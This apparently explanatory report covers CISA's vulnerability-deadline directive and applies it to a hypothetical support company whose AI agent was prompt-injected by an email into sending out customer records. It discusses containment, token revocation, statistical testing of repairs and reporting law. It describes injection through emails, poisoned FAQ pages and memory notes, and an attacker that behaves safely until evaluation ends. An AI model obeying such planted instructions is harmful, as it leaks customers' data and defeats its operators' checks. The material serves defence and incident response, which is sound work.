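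Cisco's research unit Talos found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 advisories, with 85 flaws rated critical and one already exploited.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. That is equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier because the number published grew. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that roughly 200 were exploited within 31 days of publication, similar to 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

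Google's count looks less reassuring because it is rising. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. These totals aren't comparable with VulnCheck's because Google evidently counts far fewer cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) links AI to faster discovery and exploitation. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software and build attacks from the differences. Patches already exist for these flaws, so a short repair deadline can help prevent such attacks.

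A company that treats all 100,000 CVE entries as equally urgent will spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks. It can't know which flaws attackers will choose, so it needs a rule for guessing. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends using evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact instead of severity scores alone.

### CISA's Directive 26-04

The US government adopted a rule of this kind on 10 June 2026, when CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The directive binds federal civilian agencies but does not cover national security systems or some military and intelligence systems. CISA encourages other organisations to adopt the approach. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and may leave the least dangerous until the next major upgrade.

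#### The four factors

The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines in detail.

| Factor | Question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Can strangers or other untrusted parties reach the system over a public network? | The agency |
| KEV status | Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? | CISA |
| Automation | Can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw? | CISA |
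| Impact | Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or all the information on the system? | CISA |

If the answer to the last question is no, the impact is "partial". This includes flaws that give an attacker only a small random chance of total control. The table below condenses CERT/CC's 16 combinations.

| Exposed | Automatable | Control | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
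| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

CISA gives a flaw a three-day deadline if it's exposed, automatable and gives total control, even if it has no known attacks and isn't in the KEV catalogue. The table has no factor for business impact, so a test server and a payment system with the same answers get the same deadline. A company that copies the table should assess that impact itself.

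ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026) points out that the deadlines run in calendar days, so the fix for a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday can be due on Monday. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency finds it on a system, whichever comes first. ENKVA gives two early examples. On 11 June, CISA listed an Ivanti Sentry flaw that strangers could exploit over the internet, with a deadline of 14 June. On 15 June, it listed a Cisco flaw that required a login, with a deadline of 29 June.

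A deadline can also change after it is set. If an agency takes a system off the internet, the deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control moves from 3 days to 60. If CISA then lists the flaw, the deadline returns to 3 days and the agency must also do a forensic check. In a large network, it can be hard to tell whether a system is exposed. *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04* (chrisnaish, 2026), a post by an employee of the network software company Forward Networks, explains that a system must be counted as exposed if any scan finds that it is.

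#### The forensic check

A patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it, so agencies have to look for signs of an earlier break-in when they patch the most dangerous listed flaws. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw enters the catalogue.

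| Hours | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires the check, call in the team, and set up communications that don't depend on the affected systems |
| 2–24 | Save memory contents and other data that a shutdown would erase, then patch |
| 6–24 | Begin containment without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
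| 48–72 | Write up the findings and decide whether to escalate |

The separate deadlines keep the team from patching immediately and destroying the evidence. The schedule suits a search for an intrusion that may be weeks old. For an attack in progress, starting containment after six hours would be far too late, given breakout times of half an hour.

#### The rules it replaced

CISA revoked two older directives. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from 2021, required agencies to fix every flaw in the KEV catalogue. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives BOD 22-01's standard limits as six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before about 2021 and 14 days for newer ones. runZero, a security company whose vice president Tod Beardsley used to run the KEV section at CISA, recalls that in practice most limits were two or three weeks and a few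 were one or three days, without a published reason, which the new table now provides.

Tenable also describes the forensic check as compulsory for every listed flaw that gives total control. But CERT/CC's table includes an exception for when the system isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. The agency then has 14 days and doesn't have to do the check.

Agencies had to update their policies at once and their procedures within 60 days. The repair deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, so nobody can yet say how many agencies will meet them.

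FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud companies to serve the government, requires them to follow new vulnerability rules from the same date, 7 December, and will revoke certification from those that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027. Its rules go further than CISA's on automation because companies must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the companies have evidence to the contrary. As under CISA's directive, companies that first reduce the danger, for instance by cutting a system off from the internet, need not complete the full repair by the shorter deadline. FedRAMP stresses that all the time limits are maximums.

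### Objections to the three-day limit

The law firm Wiley Rein calls the limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Meeting a three-day limit depends on having a patch that works on the system, and leaves little time to test it. The firm also warns that people could misread a rule for federal agencies as a patching schedule for every organisation.

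TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* quotes an analyst who expects small agencies and businesses to struggle, because usually only large organisations have the staff. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Beardsley doubts more than a hundred agencies can manage it today. Verizon's figures, which CISA's own officials cite, give some support to that doubt. They show that organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that a full repair took a median of 43 days.

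CISA replies that few vulnerabilities will need such a fast response. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If that is typical, agencies can move staff from the 60% to the 1%.

However, this evidence comes from only one agency, and 1% can still be a lot of work. An agency with 300,000 unrepaired flaws across its machines would have 3,000 to fix in three days. Tenable, which sells tools for this work, found that 83% of exploited flaws give an attacker total control, and concludes that agencies should expect the forensic check to be routine. Tenable's figure covers only exploited flaws, while CISA's covers all flaws, so both can be true. Tenable's finding suggests that many of the listed flaws on exposed systems will need a check as well as a patch.

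The answers the table requires may also be missing. CISA says in *BOD 26-04* (2026) that it publishes its three answers for every CVE number, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found automation and impact ratings for only 45.8% of them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings, but an agency can easily check the claim against its own list.

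Short deadlines are already common for the worst flaws. On the day the directive appeared, runZero counted 31 catalogue entries with a three-day deadline and expected many more. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, a deadline two days away for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

The objections to a three-day deadline are stronger when it applies to installing a patch than when it applies to ending the danger, since even a small company can disconnect a system or switch off a feature over a weekend. A commentator in Information Security Buzz says three days is too fast for many organisations that patch by hand, but "plenty of time" for attackers with automated tools. A longer limit would make it easier for those organisations to comply but would not make them safer.

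### A flaw with no CVE number

CISA's factors work for many AI products. VulnCheck lists AI gateways, agents and tools for building models among the products that attackers have exploited, and flaws in these can have CVE numbers like any others. The support agent's flaw is a combination of permissions and has no CVE number, which makes every factor hard to apply.

KEV status is useless for setting response times when a flaw has no CVE number, because it stays "no" even after an attacker has used the flaw to steal five thousand records.

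Whether the agent counts as exposed depends on the definition. Any stranger can send it an email, so it is arguably exposed under CERT/CC's definition. Tenable's summary of the directive bases exposure on whether outsiders can reach the system at a routable IP address. The agent may not have one, in which case a network scan would not find it.

An attacker can easily write a program that sends thousands of emails, but if an injection works 2% of the time, it is debatable whether that counts as "reliably" automating the attack. FedRAMP's rule of assuming the worst is sensible here, because each failed email takes the attacker almost no effort.

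Impact is also unclear. Misdirecting one agent is partial control, but an attacker who can extract the whole customer database gets all the information on that system. A low success rate would suggest "partial", since CERT/CC puts a small random chance of total control in that category, but that reasoning suits only attacks that an intruder can't repeat.

The last column shows the deadline if the company treats a confirmed attack on its own systems as equivalent to a KEV entry.

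| Assessor's answers for the support agent | CISA's table as written | Own attack counted as KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable, partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable, partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, automatable, partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed, automatable, total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

A literal reading of the table could let the company wait for the next upgrade after a theft. That would be especially unwise for a hosted model. The supplier may upgrade the model next week, but the agent would still have permission to email strangers. The company should therefore count attacks on its own systems, treat any channel that carries outsiders' text as exposure, and assume that attacks can be automated. With those answers and a partial impact, the response time is 14 days before an attack and 3 days after one. If the assessor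 considers the impact total, the response time is 3 days in both cases, with a forensic check after an attack.

Some attacks don't involve this kind of flaw. After the Salesloft Drift theft, for example, customers needed a deadline for revoking stolen tokens, which the table would not have provided.

### Deadlines for the support agent

The company sets a separate deadline for each of four steps. The levels come from the incident scale, where levels 1 and 2 mean serious harm may still be going on.

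| Situation | Acknowledge | Contain | Repair | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 incident | 5 min | 15 min | 3 days | 7 days |
| Level 3, limited harm | 1 h | 4 h | 14 days | 7 days |
| Level 4, blocked attempt | Next working day | Filter has already blocked it | 14 days, if a variant gets through in tests | 7 days after any repair |
| Weakness found, no attack | Next working day | 3 days | 14 days | 7 days |
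| Clock starts at | Alert or report | Alert or report | Declaration or report | End of repair |

These numbers are a starting point for one company, not an industry standard. The 15-minute limit for containment comes from the time budget. Adding 10 minutes for detection brings the total to 25, which is 4 minutes less than the average breakout time of 29. Containment time is counted from the alert because an analyst could otherwise meet the deadline by declaring the incident late. The repair limits come from applying the answers above to CISA's table, and the week for verification allows time for the staged checks that an unpredictable system needs.

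The table has no column for detection because staff can't work to a deadline for a threat they haven't noticed. The company can instead set a detection target of 10 minutes and test it with simulated attacks.

In the theft, the company took 6 hours to acknowledge the alert and 7 hours 40 minutes to contain the attack. It would have missed the first two deadlines by a wide margin and met the other two. More engineers wouldn't have helped, because the delay came from an unread alert.

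A five-minute deadline for acknowledging alerts is hard to meet at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four full-time people, before allowing for holidays and illness. A retailer of household goods can get most of the benefit more cheaply. Outside working hours, a program revokes the agent's tokens as soon as a serious alert fires, and customers' mail waits until morning. The containment deadline stays at 15 minutes, but the acknowledgement deadline moves to 8 a.m. A hospital that uses an agent for urgent messages couldn't leave them until morning, so it would have to pay for a night shift or keep people ready to take over the agent's work.

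The company also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. If the repair is late, the containment stays in place, so the agent keeps working without permission to email strangers, even if this inconveniences the couriers. Only the owner's superior can grant an extension, in writing and with a new date. An internal extension doesn't lengthen legal notice periods.

The company should test the table before adopting it. Someone raises a test alert at an awkward time, such as a Sunday evening, and notes when each step finishes. If the on-call administrator needs 25 minutes to find a laptop and log in, the company can change the equipment, the rota or the degree of automation. A 30-minute deadline would be easy to meet instead, but it would be longer than the 29 minutes the attacker needs.

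## Containing the incident and proving the repair

When the support company's analyst declares an incident at 16:00 on Wednesday, the agent can still email customer records to strangers. The company has to block this access before anyone understands the attack. Later it has to verify that the repair works, which is harder for a language model than for ordinary software.

### The first hour, the first day and the weeks after

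Microsoft divides the response into three stages and wants each to have an owner and written criteria for starting and ending. For the support agent, the stages could look like this.

| | First hour | First 24 hours | Days or weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Hold outgoing mail, pause the agent, revoke its tokens | Block variants of the email; restrict every agent that reads strangers' text and can send data out | Allow mail only to known addresses, cap records per message, improve the filter |
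| Who may order it | Analyst on duty, under a standing rule | Person leading the response | Agent's owner, with a second approver |
| Evidence to save first | The email, the running session, queued mail, token serial numbers, current settings | Other agents' logs, before their deletion date | Old settings and model version, for comparison tests |
| Service lost | Automatic replies and refunds | Outgoing mail from similar agents | Mail to a new address until someone adds it |

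Saving evidence shouldn't delay containment. The first step is to hold outgoing mail in a queue, which stops the leak without destroying evidence. The analyst can then copy the session while an administrator revokes the tokens. Pausing the agent is better than shutting it down at this point, since a shutdown may erase the text the model was working on.

In the first hour, a team often blocks the sender's address and a phrase from the email, but the attacker can change both in minutes. Microsoft therefore uses such blocklists for triage and relies on the second stage to cover related variants. The support company could have a model write several hundred rewordings of the email, then run them against a test copy of the agent to see which get past the filter.

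The third stage removes the weakness. On Friday at 16:00 the engineers take away the agent's ability to email unknown addresses. An attacker could still get around this by buying a kettle, which would make their address known. The cap on records per message limits what such an attacker could get.

### Choosing how much to stop

| Measure | Too little when | Too much when |
|---|---|---|
| Block an input pattern | The attacker can reword the message | Ordinary complaints match the pattern |
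| Remove one tool | Another tool can carry data out | The agent can't do its main job without it |
| Make the agent read-only | Data can leave through the reply itself, as in EchoLeak | Customers urgently need refunds and only the mail tool is at fault |
| Revoke its credentials | A thief has another credential, or services still accept the old one | Several agents share the account |
| Return to an earlier version | The weakness is older than that version | The newer version also fixed other flaws |
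| Shut it down | A thief has a copy of a token | One tool is at fault and people depend on the rest |

Removing the mail tool would have stopped this theft. But at 16:00 nobody knows whether the attacker has also copied a token, so revoking the credentials as well is worth a few hours of manual work. Once the logs show that the data left only by email, the company can bring the agent back to draft replies for employees to send. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations that can halt an AI system but cannot see what it is doing end up shutting down more than they need to.

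A rollback can restore earlier settings or an older model. Restoring the settings of 19 November would have removed the vulnerability, because the agent got permission to email outsiders the next day. Restoring an older model, however, could make the agent more vulnerable to injected instructions. In browser tests without extra safeguards, Anthropic found that such instructions succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

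#### One agent or all of them

A company with many agents also has to decide how many to stop. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes two options in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. An administrator can disable a single agent, or use a policy to block new tokens for every agent identity in the organisation. The two actions require different administrator roles, so the person on call needs both roles or a colleague who has the other. Microsoft also recommends running the policy in report-only mode before enforcing it. The company should prepare and test the policy beforehand, because there will be little time to do so during an attack.

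Disabling one agent may not be enough if several agents come from a shared template, which Entra calls a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity associated with it. If that happens, the administrator has to disable the blueprint.

Blocking all agents also leaves gaps. Older Microsoft tools created agents as ordinary applications, which a policy aimed at agent identities would presumably miss. The policy also only prevents new tokens from being issued, so agents and token thieves may still hold old ones.

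### Why a revoked token can keep working

If a service looks up each access token with the identity system, it can reject a revoked token at the next request. Checking the signature and expiry date locally avoids that lookup, but the service then keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

By default, services validate Entra access tokens without contacting Entra. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that disabling an account and revoking its sessions affects only the refresh tokens. An access token that an attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

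The support company might face the same problem. Suppose the identity system issued the agent's last database token at 16:35 and the administrator revoked it at 16:40. If a thief had copied the token and the database checks tokens without consulting the identity system, the thief could keep reading records until the token expired at 17:35, and the 40-minute containment time in the company's report would be wrong. The administrator can prevent this by also blocking the agent's account in the database.

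#### A 60-minute token and a 90-day token

A stolen refresh token is more dangerous than a stolen access token because the thief can exchange it for new access tokens. According to Microsoft, refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for apps that run entirely in a web page. If a thief copies a newly issued refresh token and the company revokes it eight hours later, the thief could have had up to eight hours to obtain new access tokens.

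| Stolen token | Thief's access ends after | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute access token | 1 h | 1 h |
| 90-day refresh token; services check access tokens by themselves | Up to 9 h | 90 days or more |
| 90-day refresh token; services honour revocation within 15 minutes | Up to 8 h 15 min | 90 days or more |

The stolen access token expires seven hours before it is revoked. Revoking the refresh token still matters a great deal because it stops the thief from obtaining new access tokens, but one obtained just before the eight hours were up may work for another hour. Cutting the life of access tokens from 60 minutes to 10 would shorten the thief's access by at most 50 minutes, whereas detecting the theft after one hour instead of eight would shorten it by seven hours.

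The thief can keep access for longer than 90 days because each use of a refresh token returns a new one. Microsoft's system doesn't cancel the old token, so the thief and the legitimate program can both keep refreshing without either getting an error.

Changing a password may not contain the incident, because some refresh tokens stay valid afterward. According to Microsoft's documentation, this happens when users change their own passwords and the tokens belong to a program with its own secret. Some administrator resets revoke those tokens and others don't, depending on which Microsoft console the administrator uses. The command that revokes all of a user's refresh tokens works in every case Microsoft lists, so incident instructions should name that command rather than just tell staff to "reset the account". An agent that logs in with its own key may have no refresh token, in which case the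 administrator has to replace the key.

#### Sending revocations to every service

Standards now exist for telling services about a revocation straight away. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which carries security messages between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages about changes to a session (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) sets minimum requirements for three of these messages: a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in whether a device meets the company's rules. CAEP also covers "robotic users", so agents aren't excluded.

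Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, is based on CAEP. The delays below come from Microsoft's documentation and Insinuator's tests, which measured each combination of service and event only three times.

| Change | Documented delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled, password reset or sessions revoked | Up to 15 min | Mostly 10–40 s for SharePoint and Teams; often up to 5 min for Exchange |
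| Request from a forbidden network address | None | None |
| New access policy or group membership | Up to 1 day, sometimes cut to 2 h | Not tested |
| Account enabled again | About 15 min for SharePoint and Teams; 35–40 min for Exchange | Not tested |

These delays are short enough to be useful, but few services have the feature. Insinuator could check tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found support in 33, or about 4.5%. Azure's storage and key vault services weren't among them.

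Software accounts have even less coverage. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits the feature to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's general programming interface. The feature responds when someone disables or deletes the account, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that an administrator can trigger a revocation by marking an app as compromised, but needs a separate policy to block new sign-ins. None of this would apply to the support company's own order database.

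The feature can also lengthen an attack. Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that revocation no longer depends on expiry. If no covered event occurs, a thief can use a stolen token for up to 28 hours instead of 60 to 90 minutes. In Insinuator's sample, 7 of the 33 resources issued these long-lived tokens, and setting a sign-in frequency brought the lifetime back down. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* refuses requests for longer-lived tokens because staff couldn't end a stolen session before the token expired.

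A thief with a refresh token can avoid continuous access evaluation, because programs choose whether to request a revocable access token and the thief can request an ordinary one. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) recommends combining the feature with device-bound tokens, which are meant to stop thieves from using stolen refresh tokens on other machines.

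### Why a model can't be patched like ordinary software

Engineers can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code, change those lines and repeat the attack. If the attack fails, they have good evidence that the patch works, because the program does the same thing every time.

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no single one of them makes it follow instructions in a stranger's email. Microsoft notes that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. A supplier can train the model to resist the attack, but the training may not work against other wordings and may change how the model handles genuine complaints. The same email can also fail today and work tomorrow, so one failed attempt doesn't prove that the repair worked.

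This is a strong reason to repair the system around the model where possible, for instance with the mail server's list of permitted addresses. But an injected instruction could still make the agent issue refunds below the €100 approval limit or tell a customer something false, so the company also needs to know how often injections succeed.

### How many clean tests are enough

The chance that *n* independent trials all fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives an upper bound on an attack's success rate *p* after a clean run. The 95% bound is the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time:

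(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column applies the bound to a hypothetical attack of 5,000 emails.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Successes in 5,000 emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 700 |
| 150 | 2% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

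Passing a test once is very weak evidence that a repair worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a model with 50 harmful requests, repeating each one 100 times without any special attack wording. The model gave a harmful answer at least once to about 42% of the requests.

To show a rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean trials. At 30 seconds each, these would take 25 hours on one test copy of the agent, or one hour on 25 copies. If one trial succeeds, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further success, for the same bound. It should also fix the number of trials in advance, since engineers who stop as soon as the result looks good will get a bound that is too low.

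Published bounds can differ slightly for the same result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives a bound of 16.8% for no successes in 20 trials, rather than 14%. The 16.8% figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side.

The engineers should also run the same attacks on the old version. If 4% succeed there and none of 3,000 succeed after the repair, the repair probably caused the drop. If none succeed on either version, the attacks were too weak to test the repair.

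#### Trials that aren't independent

The calculation is unreliable if the trials resemble one another. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen, with 200 attack attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If the testers had left that scenario out, they would have seen 2,600 failures in a row and calculated an upper bound of 0.12%.

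Anthropic's browser tests had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and no attack succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.23%. If the ten attempts in each scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 129 independent trials, and the bound would be 2.3%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. For the support company, testing with 3,000 copies of Monday's email would give much weaker evidence than testing with 300 different emails sent ten times each.

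### An attacker who adapts or waits

Even 3,000 varied trials measure only the attacks the engineers tried. A real attacker sees which emails fail and changes the next one, so the success rate can rise after the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different success curves over repeated attempts. The company should assign some of its testing to people or programs that revise their attacks after each failure, and report those results separately.

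Such tests can also be harsher than real attacks. Anthropic notes that its simulated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with every try. However, that risk depends on someone monitoring the failed attempts.

Singh examines an attacker who behaves perfectly until the test is over. If nobody can withdraw the approval or check the system afterwards, no test can prevent this, however strict it is, because the evaluator sees exactly what a safe system would show. The expected number of extra harmful events is at least

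*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*),

where *H* is the number of unchecked uses after approval, *v* and *p* are the rates of harm with and without the attack, and 1 − *γ* is the minimum chance that a safe system passes. Suppose the company stops checking after the repair and the attacker then sends 1,000 emails with a new method that works 2% of the time. If a safe agent would pass the company's test 95% of the time, the attacker can expect at least 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 19 successes. Making the test longer doesn't lower this number as long as safe systems still pass it as often.

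In Singh's simulated banking tasks, attacks switched on after approval caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks. Singh assumes the attacker keeps its access and can tell when the test has ended. That is plausible here because anyone can email the support agent, and Friday's notice to customers would give the attacker a good idea of when to try again.

Continued monitoring does help. In another of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see its rule and running score. The monitor also reduced the number of tasks the agent carried out.

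A limit that makes an attack impossible helps more than one that makes it unlikely to succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows mathematically that if every request has some chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If filters or other fixed limits make some requests impossible, the overall success rate levels off below 100%. For example, if each malicious email has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 5,000 has a 99% chance of at least one success. But if the mail server can send only to addresses on an approved list, none of those emails can make it send anywhere else.

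### Poisoned data and memory

New credentials and a new model version don't help if the attacker's instructions are still in something the agent reads. In a hypothetical example from the Japan AI Safety Institute, one company supplies a language model, another adapts it for call centres, and a third connects it to its own list of frequently asked questions. Someone hides an instruction in that list, and the assistant starts telling callers that all returns are free. The first two companies find nothing wrong on their side, and the third pauses the service without learning the cause. In the institute's version with a better response, monitoring flags the edit, and the third company isolates the list and switches to a safe copy without stopping the service.

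The support agent reads help pages, so its engineers should compare every page with an approved copy. They also have to rebuild the search index, because it can keep a page's old text after someone corrects the page.

Memory poses the same problem for agents that keep notes between sessions. An injected email could make such an agent save a note like "send a copy of each order to this address", and the note would survive a restart. To clean the memory, the engineers:

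1. save a complete copy as evidence
2. list every entry written since the first known attack, on Monday at 09:00
3. restore the memory from before that time
4. add back the later entries that a person has checked.

This loses or delays up to two and a half days of legitimate notes. It also depends on the 09:00 estimate, so the engineers should search older entries for addresses and instructions that don't belong there. If the attacker tampered with training data instead, the institute suggests returning to an earlier model, or removing the bad data and retraining.

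### When the supplier controls the model

The support company can't retrain or inspect its hosted model, and the supplier may not offer the previous version. The company can still change the agent's tools, permissions and filters, or move to another supplier. It should send the supplier the attack email and the exact model version, and ask whether the supplier has changed anything since Monday.

Suppliers may disagree about who is responsible. In another of the Japanese institute's scenarios, an agent ships goods without authorisation after reading an outside report that contained hidden instructions. One company blames unexpected commands, another reports normal operation, and nobody finds the cause. A record of what passed between the components would let the companies locate the fault. The support company should therefore agree with its suppliers beforehand on which logs they'll provide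 and how fast.

The 3,000 clean trials apply only to the model version and settings tested. If the supplier changes either, the company has to repeat the trials, although a smaller sample can quickly show whether anything has become much worse.

### The watch period and the return to service

Microsoft wants each watch period to have explicit closing criteria. A quiet week isn't enough, because the attacker may not have tried anything. The affected company can instead spread its test attacks over the period, so that a change in the hosted model partway through would show up in the results. About 430 attacks a day for seven days makes 3,010. Most can run on a test copy, but a few should go through the live mailbox every day, using invented customer records, to check that the real filters and limits are switched on.

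If an attack succeeds or the model version changes, the seven days start again. If staff merely find a false alarm, they don't.

The agent can return to limited work during the watch period. At first it drafts replies and an employee sends them. Then it answers customers by itself but can't issue refunds, and finally it gets its refund permission back. Before it sends anything unsupervised, the owner and the security lead should both confirm that:

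- every service rejects the agent's old tokens and keys, which an administrator has checked by trying them
- the mail server refuses unlisted addresses, and refuses all mail if the list fails to load
- the help pages, search index and any stored memory match approved copies
- the attack trials have reached the agreed number without a success
- the alert for bulk queries fires within ten minutes in a live test
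- someone on duty can stop the agent again without asking permission.

The agent gets new credentials because the company may not have found every copy of the old ones. If any of the conditions isn't met, the agent keeps drafting replies, which takes some staff time but means a person reads each message before it goes out.

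## Meeting legal reporting deadlines

The support company may have to tell a regulator about the theft long before it finishes testing the repair. This reporting deadline is separate from the containment deadline, so revoking the agent's tokens doesn't pause it. The company set its own 15-minute containment limit, counted from the alert, to stop an attacker in time. Lawmakers set reporting deadlines so that authorities can warn others and investigate, and these usually run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

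Slow detection doesn't make a report late, because the clock hasn't started yet. Punctual reports are therefore poor evidence of good monitoring.

### When an organisation becomes aware

| Law | What starts the clock |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation becomes aware |
| SB 53, California's law on frontier models | The developer discovers the incident |
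| RAISE Act, New York's equivalent | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| US securities rule | The company determines that the incident is material, meaning important to investors |

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text of the AI Act's incident-reporting rule. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. The rule's words "where applicable" suggest that a provider can lose days of its reporting time if a deployer notices an incident and doesn't tell it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would therefore give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties would pass to the deployer. The draft doesn't define "aware".

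Under GDPR, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may investigate briefly first. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) prevents a developer from delaying the reporting deadline by putting off a formal decision, because "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" also start the clock.

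In the support-agent case, the company can defend the position that it became aware of the breach under GDPR at 16:00 on Wednesday, when it confirmed the theft from the query log. A regulator might argue for 15:00, when the analyst opened the alert, or even 09:00, when the alert fired. The company should record all three times and plan to meet the deadline counted from the earliest.

If a supplier loses the data, the company's GDPR reporting period normally starts when the supplier notifies the company. GDPR requires suppliers to give this notice without undue delay but doesn't specify a number of hours, so the company should set one in the contract.

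### What a first report may leave out

Most of these laws accept an incomplete first report. New York lets a developer file an amended report, and Article 73 lets a provider complete its report later. For example, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but may not know by then whether the damage is irreversible. Under the draft guidance, it should send an initial report anyway.

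New York's form requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California's law lists the same four items, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database.

GDPR requires more, but an organisation can supply it in stages. On Wednesday evening, the support company could already write most of its report.

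| Item | First report |
|---|---|
| What happened | A stranger's email made an AI agent send customer records to an outside address |
| People and data | About 5,000 customers, according to the query log; names, addresses and orders |
| Likely consequences | Convincing fraud attempts that mention a real order |
| Measures taken | Outgoing mail held, tokens revoked at 16:40 |
| Still unknown | Whether the attacker copied a token; whether other agents received the email |
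| Contact | The company's data protection officer |

The row of unknowns protects the company from Salesloft's mistake of assuring customers that they were safe before it knew.

### Rules for AI systems and models

| Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
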